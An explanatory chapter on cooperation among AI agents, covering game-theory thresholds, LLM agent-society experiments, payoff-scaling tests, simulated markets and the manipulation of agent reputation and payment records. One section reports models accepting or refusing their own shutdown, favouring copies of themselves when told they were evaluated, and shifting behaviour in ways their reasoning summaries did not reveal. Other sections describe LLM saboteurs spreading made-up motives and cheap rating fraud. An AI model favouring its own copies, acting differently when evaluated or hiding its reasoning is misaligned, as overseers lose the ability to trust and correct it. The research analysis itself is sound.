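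In the Snowdrift game, also known as Chicken, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Two firms' agents face this game if they rely on the same faulty price list and either could correct it for both. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) covers these games as well as Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does.

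### How much assortment each game needs

Let each agent again have a share r of its meetings with its own type and the rest with partners drawn at random.

- When cooperators are rare, they earn rR + (1 − r)S and defectors earn P. Cooperators spread if rR + (1 − r)S > P, that is, if r > (P − S)/(R − S).
- When cooperators are common, they earn R and a rare defector earns rP + (1 − r)T. Cooperators resist defectors if R > rP + (1 − r)T, that is, if r > (T − R)/(T − P).

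| Game | T, R, P, S | For rare cooperators to spread | For common cooperators to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | r above 1/3 | r above 1/2 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 2, 0 | r above 1/2 | No assortment needed |
| Snowdrift | 5, 3, 0, 1 | No assortment needed | r above 2/5 |

In the b and c game, cooperation can get started and keep defectors out under the same condition, r > c/b, because a player gains c by defecting against any partner. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, so keeping defectors out takes more assortment than getting cooperation started. At r = 0.4, for example, cooperators spread when rare, but the population settles with only one third cooperating.

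In the Stag Hunt, the difficulty is getting cooperation started. Under random matching, cooperators do better than defectors only when more than two thirds of the population already cooperates. Raising r to 0.3 lowers that threshold to 38%. Once the population is cooperative, random matching does no harm, because a defector earns 3 while everyone else earns 4. A platform could therefore match cooperators with each other at first and later go back to random matching.

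Snowdrift has the opposite problem. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 while they earn 0, so cooperation starts without help, but under random matching it stops spreading at one third of the population. A pair earns 6 in total whether one or both cooperate, so the population loses payoff only in the four out of nine pairs where both defect. An r of 0.2 raises cooperation to 58%.

### What retaliation can do

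Now suppose that partners stay together and that an agent answers a defection by defecting for good. A defector gets T once and P from then on, which averages (1 − w)T + wP when w is the continuation probability. Cooperation holds if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

or one half with Axelrod's payoffs. This is the threshold for r with w in its place, because in both cases a defector receives T part of the time and P for the rest.

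Tit-for-Tat needs a higher w because it forgives. With the same payoffs, w must be at least two thirds to deter a partner from defecting once and then accepting one round of retaliation. The difference is easy to overlook because the two conditions are the same in the b and c game.

In the Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates, so there is no cheating for retaliation to deter. Players defect only because they doubt their partner will cooperate, and evidence of past cooperation can remove that doubt. This would explain why records of past play with changing partners worked much better in CoopEval's Stag Hunt than in its dilemmas.

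In Snowdrift the formula gives a w of two fifths, but an agent that carries out its threat to retaliate hurts itself. Against a partner that keeps defecting, it gets 0 by retaliating and 1 by giving in. A partner that expects it to give in has no reason to stop defecting. A cooperator that leaves a defector also gives up 1 point a round, and gains only if it finds a better partner.

### Forty agents advised by a language model

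In 2026, de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, varied the game, the network and the rule by which agents change their behaviour. They placed 40 agents on a fixed network for 50 rounds. Each agent had a propensity to cooperate, a number between 0 and 1 that averaged 0.55 at the start. A round went as follows:

1. A language model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, received the agent's propensity, its recent history and its neighbours' latest behaviour. It recommended cooperating or defecting and stated its confidence.
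2. A second call to the model criticised the recommendation, and a fixed formula combined the two answers.
3. The agent made one move towards all its neighbours. Its probability of cooperating was a weighted average of its propensity and the recommendation.
4. Another formula updated the propensity. It gave 40% of the weight to imitating neighbours that earned more, 35% to the agent's own payoff per game and 25% to the model's advice.

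In round 30, the researchers set six agents' propensity to zero, to see whether cooperation would recover. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last ten rounds.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma 60%, Snowdrift 62%, Stag Hunt 64% |
| Network | Watts–Strogatz 60%, Erdős–Rényi 55%, Barabási–Albert 46% |
| Language model | Llama 3.3 60%, Hermes 4 57%, DeepSeek-V3.2 34%, Qwen3-235B 34% |
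| Update rule | Full rule 61%, model's advice only 60% |

The comparison of update rules averages ten runs, but the other comparisons use only one run per condition. Cooperation hardly differed among the three networks before round 30, when it was about 68% on all of them. The gap between them therefore reflects how well each population recovered, and a single run is weak evidence of that.

Cooperation should have differed much more between the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt had the payoffs in the table of thresholds, while Snowdrift had a T of 4. In a large population with random matching, the replicator dynamics would take cooperation to 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 50% in Snowdrift, and either 0% or 100% in the Stag Hunt. A network changes these figures, but there is no obvious reason it would bring all three games to about 60%. The differences between games were also smaller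 than the usual round-to-round fluctuation.

De Curtò and de Zarzà take the similarity as a sign that their system transfers from one game to another. They also say it steers agents in the Stag Hunt towards mutual cooperation, but a rise in cooperation from 55% to 64% gives little support to that claim.

### What the rule contributed and what the model contributed

The formula for updating propensities probably explains much of the similarity. Its payoff component turns an agent's average payoff per game into a target for cooperation:

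| Average payoff per game | Target |
|---|---|
| 5 | 92% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0 | 17% |

The component ignores what the agent did to earn the payoff. A defector that takes 5 points from every neighbour moves towards cooperating 92% of the time, although an agent learning from its own rewards would learn to keep defecting. So the formula makes successful agents more cooperative in any game, even if they succeeded by exploiting others.

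The model's advice had almost no effect through this formula. At the average settings, each round's advice closed only about 1% of the gap between an agent's propensity and the recommended move. But the advice also directly affected the choice of move, with a weight of about one quarter. An agent with a propensity of 0.53 would have about a 65% chance of cooperating if the model recommended cooperation and about a 40% chance if it recommended defection.

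Other tests fit this calculation. Changing the weight of the advice in the formula from 5% to 45% changed cooperation by only about a tenth. Raising the agents' average trust in the model from 0.10 to 0.65, which also affects their moves directly, raised cooperation from 49% to 83%. Replacing Llama with DeepSeek or Qwen lowered cooperation to 34%. Cooperation therefore depended heavily on which model gave the advice and how closely agents followed it.

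The update rule mattered more for how cooperation changed over time. When the researchers removed imitation and payoffs, so that propensities followed only the advice, average cooperation stayed the same, but agents split into constant cooperators and constant defectors, and the overall rate barely changed from round to round. Since the model was given each agent's propensity, it may have recommended more of what the agent was already doing.

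The starting propensity, which the researchers also chose, had a large effect. In runs without the disturbance in round 30, populations that started at 25% or less ended with at most 40% cooperation, while those that started at 40% or more ended with at least 69%.

For comparison, agents that moved at random cooperated 49% of the time, agents that only imitated successful neighbours 11%, and agents using Q-learning 73%. De Curtò and de Zarzà treat the Q-learning result as an upper bound on cooperation. The rate may instead be high because the agents had barely begun to learn, since defecting always earns an agent more in a round of this game. Son and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 100,000 rounds, compared with 50 here, and those agents defected on many networks. De Curtò and de Zarzà also state that all four language models did better than agents that simply averaged their neighbours'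 propensities, which cooperated 49.5% of the time, but in their results DeepSeek and Qwen did not.

### Multiplying every payoff

Experimenters can more easily test whether language models respond to payoffs at all by changing only the payoffs. Multiplying T, R, P and S by ten leaves the game the same in theory, because every threshold above is a ratio of two payoff differences and the ten cancels out.

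Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran this test on a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were penalties that each model had to keep low. Both players got 2 if they cooperated and 6 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, and Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern, and in Vietnamese at the smallest scale it seemed to seek high penalties.

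*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five newer commercial models, ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, and five languages. Over 10,000 games between copies of the same model, cooperation again shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across the five did not describe any of them. The models' next moves also tended to depend more on their own last move than on their partner's, whereas Tit-for-Tat copies its partner's last move.

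People also respond to the size of the stakes, though usually modestly. An agent could have a good reason to respond to the stakes if it cared about something besides the penalties. For example, an agent with a fixed dislike of betrayal would defect more as the penalties grew and outweighed that dislike. This might explain Mistral's behaviour, but GPT-4o defected less as the penalties grew.

Other results look more like the models misread the prompt. Each prompt told the model it was either cooperative or selfish. At scales where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative. The prompt described a police interrogation, so the models might have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police, but this doesn't explain why the effect changed with the size of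 the penalties. The comparison between languages is also flawed because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward.

Models do respond to changes that affect the incentives themselves. In a second experiment, Huynh and colleagues had three players each decide whether to put 10 units into a pool, which was multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared equally. A contributor gets back a third of what its own 10 units become, so it always loses by contributing, but the loss shrinks from 6.3 units to 3.3 to 0.3 as the multiplier rises. All three models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. A difference between two experiments with different payoffs can therefore reflect the incentives, the size of the numbers or both.

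### Changing the rewards and the counterpart

Scaling tests assume that a model cares only about its own payoff. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) examined that assumption in GPT 5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model learned that it was one of many instances that earned credits for work and paid 10 credits a round for computing. An instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down. The model then chose between two packages of work, each with a payment for itself and one for another instance. The other instance had no move, so the task was not a matrix game.

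The experiment varied three things:

- The rewards were credits, tasks that the model tended to prefer, or survival.
- The prompt described the other instance as the model's own continuation, a fork of it, another copy with a different history, or a different model. In some versions the different model had similar goals or similar abilities, or had spent its spare resources on video games.
- The other instance would never learn of the choice, or future counterparts would see it. A third version called the task a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its own credits, averaged over many runs.

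GPT 5.6 Sol valued credits for the other instance as highly as its own if the prompt called that instance a continuation or a fork, or said it had similar goals. Otherwise, it valued them less. It often accepted its own shutdown so that its continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but it almost never did so for a fork, even though the two prompts differed only in that label.

When future counterparts could see its choices, GPT 5.6 Sol gave away more credits and more of its preferred tasks, but it made the same choices about shutdown. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every counterpart's credits as highly as its own, and visibility made little difference. The main exception was the counterpart that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down.

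The models again responded differently in the evaluation version. GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less generous, while Fable began to favour copies of itself over other instances. Perrault and Wilder note that favouring copies is one way to do well across many runs, since copies are likely to make the same choices.

These findings affect how to read a payoff matrix. Suppose an agent playing with Axelrod's payoffs adds some fraction of its partner's points to its own when it chooses a move.

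| Weight on the partner's points | T, R, P, S as the agent values them | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Snowdrift |
| 1 | 5, 6, 2, 5 | Harmony |

If the weight is above two thirds, the agent does best by its own standard when it cooperates with everyone, so it doesn't need reputation or the threat of retaliation as a reason to cooperate. But when it meets a defector, it earns nothing each round while the defector earns 5 points. If operators keep the programs that earn the most points, such agents will need partner selection or assortment to survive.

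Perrault and Wilder warn that framing can change the models' behaviour dramatically, so choices about fictional credits may not predict choices elsewhere. GLM 5.3 referred to the situation as a test or simulation in 19% of its answers even when the prompt did not mention one. The models' stated reasons were incomplete. Several shifts in GPT 5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning, so an operator could not have detected them from the summaries.

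### From one matrix to another

Tasks differ in difficulty even among experiments that are all called Prisoner's Dilemma. The table applies the two thresholds to the payoffs from several of these experiments.

| Experiment | T, R, P, S | Rare cooperators spread | Common cooperators resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | 5, 3, 1, 0 | r above 1/3 | r above 1/2 |
| Partner choice by Anastassacos and colleagues | 4, 3, 1, 0 | r above 1/3 | r above 1/3 |
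| CoopEval | 3, 2, 1, 0 | r above 1/2 | r above 1/2 |
| Ren and Zeng's grid at T = 1.2 | 1.2, 1, 0, 0 | Any r above 0 | r above 1/6 |
| Payoff scaling, as negative points | 0, −2, −6, −10 | r above 1/2 | r above 1/3 |

A rule for choosing neighbours that produced an r of 0.2 would be enough on Ren and Zeng's grid but not with any of the other payoffs. So if the same rule succeeds in one experiment and fails in another, it doesn't necessarily work better for one kind of agent.

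A network can have the opposite effect when the order of the payoffs changes. De Curtò and de Zarzà cite Hauert and Doebeli's finding that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can inhibit it in Snowdrift. The formula for r would not predict this, because in the formula more assortment always helps cooperators. But the formula treats r as constant, whereas on a network r changes as agents copy their neighbours.

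A further difficulty is that language models don't always adjust to the new game. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities cooperated 53% of the time in a Stag Hunt, only slightly more than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used, an agent facing an average partner would have earned about 2.6 points by cooperating and 2.1 by defecting. The agents could have earned more with the same partners by cooperating every time.

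A model's cooperation rate in one game is also a poor predictor of how it plays other games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while success in coordination games ranged only from 62% to 85%. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. An operator that picks a model for its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore get one that demands no less in bargaining than the models it rejected.

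## Agent markets where a platform or a rating decides who trades

Picking a model to act for a client is one of three decisions that engineers call routing. The three affect cooperation differently:

- A task router sends each task to the agent most likely to do it well, or to the cheapest one that is good enough. It decides who works with whom, but on skill and price.
- A model router picks the language model that acts for a user. This changes how the user's side plays and leaves its partners the same.
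- A reputation-based router steers trade towards agents with good records, so an agent's conduct affects whom it meets next.

A task router trained only for accuracy or cost gives agents no reason to deal honestly with one another. Suppose it picks the agent with the highest success rate minus a penalty for price. If an agent does good work for the router's client but cheats the agents it buys data from, its victims bear the loss, while its own success rate doesn't fall and its price doesn't rise. Its price may even fall, because a defector in the b and c game saves c in every exchange and can undercut honest competitors by up to c.

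Cheating a client lowers an agent's recorded success rate only if somebody notices. Suppose an honest agent makes obvious mistakes in 10% of its tasks, so its recorded success rate is 90%. An agent that always returns worthless work that looks finished records 95% if clients notice only one case in 20, so the router would choose the cheating agent. If the router stops learning after its training, agents keep their customers however they behave, much as they keep their neighbours on a fixed network.

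### A simulated market with eight sets of rules

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market of 18 traders, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader can produce one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it produces and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. When two traders swap one unit each, both end up 2 points better off, as in the b and c game with b = 3 and c = 1. A trader that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

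Ng and Shen prompted the traders to pursue only their own gain. Each trader had seven to nine neighbours to trade with, could send private and public messages, and saw a summary of its dealings with every past partner. Ng and Shen then added programs that always cheat: four in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight in round 151. By then, cheats made up 47% of the market.

One version of the market offered communication and nothing else. Each of the others added one mechanism:

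- Global reputation shows every trader a score for all the others.
- Network rewiring also shows scores, and lets traders drop neighbours and request new ones.
- Mediation offers a program that carries out a swap if both traders hand it over, so that neither can cheat.
- Contracting lets two traders sign a contract under which one that fails to deliver pays the other 6 points.
- Governance adds an automatic regulator that warns, fines and finally suspends traders, for example if they cheat in more than 40% of their recent trades.
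- The judicial system lets a victim pay 1 point to file a complaint. If the complaint succeeds, the victim receives 3 points and the cheat pays 5.
- Costly sanctions let any trader pay 1 point to take 3 points from another.

The table gives the average number of points per honest trader.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds | Compared with communication alone |
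|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 | +29% |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 336 | 1,352 | +12% |
| Governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 | +7% |
| Communication alone | 318 | 283 | 1,209 | – |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | 1,130 | −7% |
| Global reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 | −9% |
| Judicial system | 206 | 189 | 852 | −30% |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 | −43% |

With communication alone, honest traders still earned 89% of their original income when almost half the market cheated. But even these traders kept the same neighbours for 200 rounds, remembered how each had behaved and could refuse any trade, so they could already retaliate and choose among partners. The last column therefore shows what each mechanism adds to repeated play, which is a harder test than adding it to a market of strangers.

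The comparison between global reputation and network rewiring is the most informative about pairing. Traders saw scores under both, but only rewiring let them replace a neighbour, and they earned 22% more under rewiring. Learning agents likewise benefited from information about others' conduct mainly when they could use it to choose partners.

Ng and Shen do not report how often traders defected under each mechanism, and they give the number of trades for only three mechanisms. Traders completed 12,563 trades with communication alone, 8,330 with mediation and 2,717 with contracting. Under contracting, they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Under mediation, 58% of trades went through the mediator, and none of the direct trades ended in defection. Traders earned more with mediation than with communication alone, though they made a third fewer trades. The number of trades is therefore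 a poor measure of how well this market worked, even though Ng and Shen describe trade volume and earnings as correlated.

Sanctions and complaints did badly even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Sanctions more likely failed because traders wasted points punishing one another than because they left punishment to others, which is Ng and Shen's explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, traders should have earned about as much as with communication alone.

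These results come from one run per mechanism, so the small differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance. The mediation prompt also described delegating as the traders' strongest tool against defection, which may have helped mediation win.

In a second experiment, Ng and Shen kept mediation and replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs that used a language model to write messages. Honest traders earned 14% more under the first version of the saboteurs' prompt and 13% less under the most harmful of the six versions. Because the saboteurs were meant to cause harm, the 14% gain suggests that chance alone can change the results a lot.

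The most harmful saboteurs cited real trades and made up motives for them that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. The public record of trades was accurate, but it did not protect honest traders from these false explanations. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, trades between honest traders fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

### A score that forgives quickly

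Each trader's reputation score in this market starts at 1 and changes after every trade:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome.

The outcome is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. A trader at 1.0 that cheats once still scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Its next honest trade raises the score to 0.91, and 22 honest trades in a row raise it above 0.99. A trader at 1.0 would have to cheat seven times in a row to fall below 0.5.

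If a platform sent work to every trader with this score above 0.8, a trader that cheated in every tenth trade would never lose a customer, because its score would stay between about 0.85 and 0.94. With b = 3 and c = 1, it would earn 21 points in ten trades, compared with 20 for an honest trader. The platform could give the latest outcome more weight, but then a single accident would lower an honest trader's score more.

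Another problem is that newcomers start with a perfect score of 1.0, so a trader that has cheated always scores lower than a stranger. If it could return under a new name, it would get a perfect score again. Ng and Shen's traders could not change names, but the cheats that joined the market started with perfect scores.

### When a good record is worth betraying

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its identity. Clients entrust more business to an agent with a longer, better record. The agent then has more to lose by cheating, but it can also take more in a single betrayal.

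Let v be the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in each period. If the agent is honest, it keeps a share f as its fee. If it cheats, it takes a larger share θ, but it loses its record, pays k to return and starts again with a smaller amount of business, v₀. The agent values next period's income at β times current income, so β plays much the same role as the continuation probability w.

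In the simplest version of the model, records change so slowly that v and v₀ are practically constant. The condition for honesty then follows in four steps:

1. Permanent honesty is worth fv/(1 − β).
2. A betrayal brings θv immediately and costs k.
3. The returning agent has no good record to protect. If k is less than (θ − f)v₀, it does best to cheat again in every period, which is worth β(θv₀ − k)/(1 − β).
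4. Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the other two together, which simplifies to

[f − (1 − β)θ]v ≥ βθv₀ − k.

If a returning agent gets no business and k is zero, the right-hand side disappears and the condition becomes β ≥ (θ − f)/θ. This is the same as the threshold for permanent retaliation, (T − R)/(T − P), with T = θ as the payoff for cheating, R = f for honesty and P = 0 after cheating. The amount of business cancels out because a better record raises the gain and the loss from cheating in the same proportion.

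Gatta and colleagues use f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7 in most of their calculations, which puts the threshold for β at about 0.914. For an agent with business of 100, betrayal is worth 70, while honesty is worth 120 at β = 0.95 but only 60 at β = 0.9. Below the threshold, every improvement in the agent's record increases the advantage of cheating, so clients would be wrong to trust it more as its rating rises.

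These figures assume a steady flow of business, but a single large task can tempt even a patient agent to steal. Suppose the agent with business of 100 and β = 0.95 receives one task worth 300. If it is honest, it gets a fee of 18 now and later business worth 114, a total of 132, compared with 210 if it steals. It would stay honest only on tasks worth up to about 178, so a platform that gives the largest tasks to the highest-rated agents may itself tempt them to steal.

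Letting a cheater return under a new identity changes the result much more. At β = 0.95 and with free re-entry, the agent with business of 100 gains by cheating if its new identity attracts business of more than 3.8. If newcomers attract 10, a re-entry cost of about 4.2 would be enough to deter it. When records can grow, an agent that can rebuild its reputation quickly loses even less by starting again.

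However, in Gatta and colleagues' comparison, having to start again is a harsher punishment than carrying on under the old name with a damaged record, if that record still attracts more business than a newcomer gets. In their full calculations, forcing cheats to restart generally reduced the range of situations in which cheating was profitable.

Which of the two deters more depends on how the market treats newcomers. In the numerical examples by Gatta and colleagues, newcomers get 1% of the maximum business. In Ng and Shen's market, the score ranks newcomers above anyone who has ever cheated. Like the initial period of defection among agents that can leave, giving newcomers little business deters serial cheats but also hurts honest newcomers.

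### Deposits as a financial penalty

A platform can also require a deposit, or stake, which the agent loses if it cheats. Let s be the deposit as a share of the agent's business. The gain from betrayal falls from θ to θ − s. But the deposit also ties up money that the agent could use elsewhere, which costs it a for each unit in every period. Honesty then pays if

[f − as − (1 − β)(θ − s)]v ≥ β(θ − s)v₀ − k.

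The table applies this to an agent with business of 100, with β = 0.95, a = 0.03 and free re-entry.

| Deposit as a share of business | Business a new identity can attract before cheating pays |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| 30% | 8.2 |
| 60% | 38.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the right-hand side of the condition. Repeatedly cheating under new names becomes far less profitable because the agent loses a deposit each time.

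Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit makes extra business less valuable to an honest agent, which then puts no more effort into the quality of its work and may put in less. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Their model assumes that every betrayal is penalized, but in a real market somebody would first have to establish that the agent cheated.

### What a good rating costs

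*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a public register of AI agents and their ratings that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Unlike the ratings described so far, those in this register often do not reflect real dealings. By mid-May, it held about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid entry that listed a service.

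Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, without proof that the two have ever dealt with each other. The owner can get round the ban by opening another account. The register's summary function returns the plain average of the ratings a user selects. If an agent has n ratings that average m, on a scale up to 100, raising the average to 90 takes

n(90 − m)/10

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one. The median agent on each blockchain also needed only one, at a median cost of $0.0027 on Base. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much.

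The register doesn't enforce a rating scale. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. A median would resist such attacks better, because an attacker would have to supply about half of the ratings to control it.

ERC-8004's designers warn against averaging all ratings and expect users to decide whose ratings to count. But Xiong and colleagues found little information to base that decision on. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment that the agents' main payment system uses.

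Many reviewers also appeared to belong to coordinated groups, because the first money in their accounts came from the same source. Xiong and colleagues flagged 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. When they removed these reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left.

A shared source of money does not prove fraud, however, because companies that manage wallets for many customers' agents also fund them from one account (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*). The flagged ratings also did not always raise agents' scores. Among agents that had other ratings too, the median effect of the flagged ones was to raise an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lower it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

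### Payments are easy to fake too

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task. Many of these payments would be made through x402, a system that lets a program pay for data or computing as part of an ordinary web request. The seller's server replies with a price, the buyer sends a signed authorisation, and an intermediary records the payment on a blockchain. The intermediary also pays the transaction fee, so a seller can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing.

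Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days up to June 2026. They sorted the payments by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control.

| Where the money went | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21% |
| To another wallet in a group with links such as a shared funder | 64% |
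| To a recipient outside any group they could identify | 15% |

The circular payments in the first row made up 54% of the total value. At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name. Payments within a linked group are not evidence that one agent chose to trade with another, though they may be a company's internal bookkeeping and not an attempt to deceive. A platform that ranked sellers by their number of payments would send buyers to whichever seller generated the most of its own traffic.

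### Rating sellers through providers the buyer already pays

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built the rating system in *Anduin* on the fact that fake accounts can pay one another for almost nothing but cannot fake a payment from a genuine buyer. They did the research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use. Their data cover 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains over 157 days from March to August 2026. The payments involved 162,882 buyers and 50,390 sellers, and the median payment was one cent.

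Ramji and colleagues also cite the $0.0027 figure from the ERC-8004 study as the cost of manipulating a "median reputation". In that study, $0.0027 is the median cost, and the reputation is an average. It is also the price of adding a rating to ERC-8004, so it does not show what it costs to distort a ranking based on x402 payments.

Anduin rates a seller that a buyer has never used as follows:

1. It starts with the providers that the buyer already pays.
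2. It finds other customers of those providers.
3. It looks at which other sellers those customers pay.
4. It gives each seller a score that depends on how much money has passed along every link from the buyer to that seller.

In an example from the paper, a buyer has paid its usual provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to that provider and the new seller, and a second has paid $1 to each. In the strictest version of the rating, the buyer's $4 limits the total, so the new seller scores 4. In the second version, each customer can use the full $4, so the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, for a score of 5. The third version counts the buyer's $4 once for each customer and lets them share the resulting $8, so the seller scores 8.

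A fraudulent seller can create any number of fake customers, and when they pay the seller, it keeps the money. But to influence a buyer's ratings, the fake customers must also pay a provider that the buyer already uses, and the seller doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that in all three versions, to get a score of m dollars, the seller must pay at least m dollars to outside providers, however many accounts it creates. The proof assumes that the seller doesn't own any of the buyer's usual providers.

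To test the ratings, they took 813 buyers that paid a new seller within 30 days of a cutoff date. They checked how often each method had ranked that seller first and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers. The table compares three simple methods with Anduin's third version.

| Rating based on | Actual next seller ranked first | Cost of coming first for all buyers |
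|---|---|---|
| Number of customers overall | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Spending by customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin predicted the next seller about as well as the best simple method and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Manipulating it cost $8,259, which is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. But an attacker can also target individual buyers. Coming first in the ranking for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would have cost only $291. A place in the top 25 for all buyers cost $554.

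Whether such costs deter an attacker depends on how much it can take afterwards, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. A seller that could capture more than a fifth of the buyers' usual spending and deliver nothing would still profit. The attacker also gets the services it buys from the outside providers, so its real loss may be smaller than what it pays.

The buyers in the test were not typical. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anybody in the following 30 days. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but groups of wallets belonging to one operator could remain in the data. Given what Ling and colleagues found on Base, some of the 813 may be such wallets, and their payments would be easy to predict if a program made them all pay the same sellers.

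### What a payment record leaves out

A payment record shows who paid whom, when and how much. In an exchange of money for work, this records the buyer's move but not whether the seller delivered. Nobody can therefore use these data to calculate a cooperation rate or tell whether ratings made sellers more honest. Anduin's test measures whether a rating predicts whom a buyer will pay next, and a popular but dishonest seller could do well on it.

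Repeat business is better evidence, since a buyer that has noticed it was cheated has little reason to return. However, 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in the 90-day data had only one payment. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a seller. This produced their most accurate rating, which ranked the next seller first for 25.5% of buyers. They left it out of the main cost comparison because an attacker would have to wait as well as pay, and they could not put a price on waiting.

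Anduin also offers little protection against the betrayal that Gatta and colleagues describe. A seller can earn its rating by serving real customers for months and then start to cheat. Every payment it receives before its victims notice still counts in its favour. Anduin's security proof treats a payment from an honest buyer as a sign of genuine service, but here the honest buyers are being cheated.

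Somebody would have to check the work to record the seller's move. Ramji and colleagues note that outside evaluators can require a minimum of about $1, a hundred times the median payment. Buyers could report on quality themselves, but their reports would be ratings again, with the same problem of fake reviewers.

### Asking agents whom they prefer

A platform could instead ask every agent to rank possible partners from its own experience, which fake accounts cannot alter, and then use a central procedure to form the pairs. In the best-known procedure, deferred acceptance, each agent on one side of the market proposes to its first choice. Each agent on the other side provisionally keeps the best proposal it has received and rejects the rest. Rejected agents propose to the next partner on their list until nobody has another proposal to make.

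Suppose two buyers propose to two sellers, with these preferences:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | Seller X | Seller Y |
| Buyer 2 | Seller Y | Seller X |
| Seller X | Buyer 2 | Buyer 1 |
| Seller Y | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |

If everyone reports truthfully, both buyers get their first choice and both sellers get their second. But seller X can get its first choice, buyer 2, by falsely claiming that it would never work with buyer 1. Buyer 1 then proposes to seller Y, which drops buyer 2, and buyer 2 turns to seller X. The buyers cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report.

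A language model acting for a buyer should therefore tell the truth, but it may fail to do so, just as some models in CoopEval did not use a helpful mediator. A model acting for a seller may have a reason to lie, but lying successfully takes a good deal of information about the others' preferences.

In Ng and Shen's market, a central procedure also depended on what agents reported, because traders voted on the mediator's rules. Ng and Shen prompted the most harmful saboteurs to vote for rules that gave honest traders less protection. But traders voted at the start of the simulation and the first saboteurs arrived in round 51, so the experiment could not show whether dishonest votes would have weakened the mediator.

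Even truthful rankings reward honest dealing only where agents have experience of one another. A buyer can put a seller that cheated it at the bottom of its list, but to rank sellers it has never met, it would need the same public records and ratings that fake accounts can distort.
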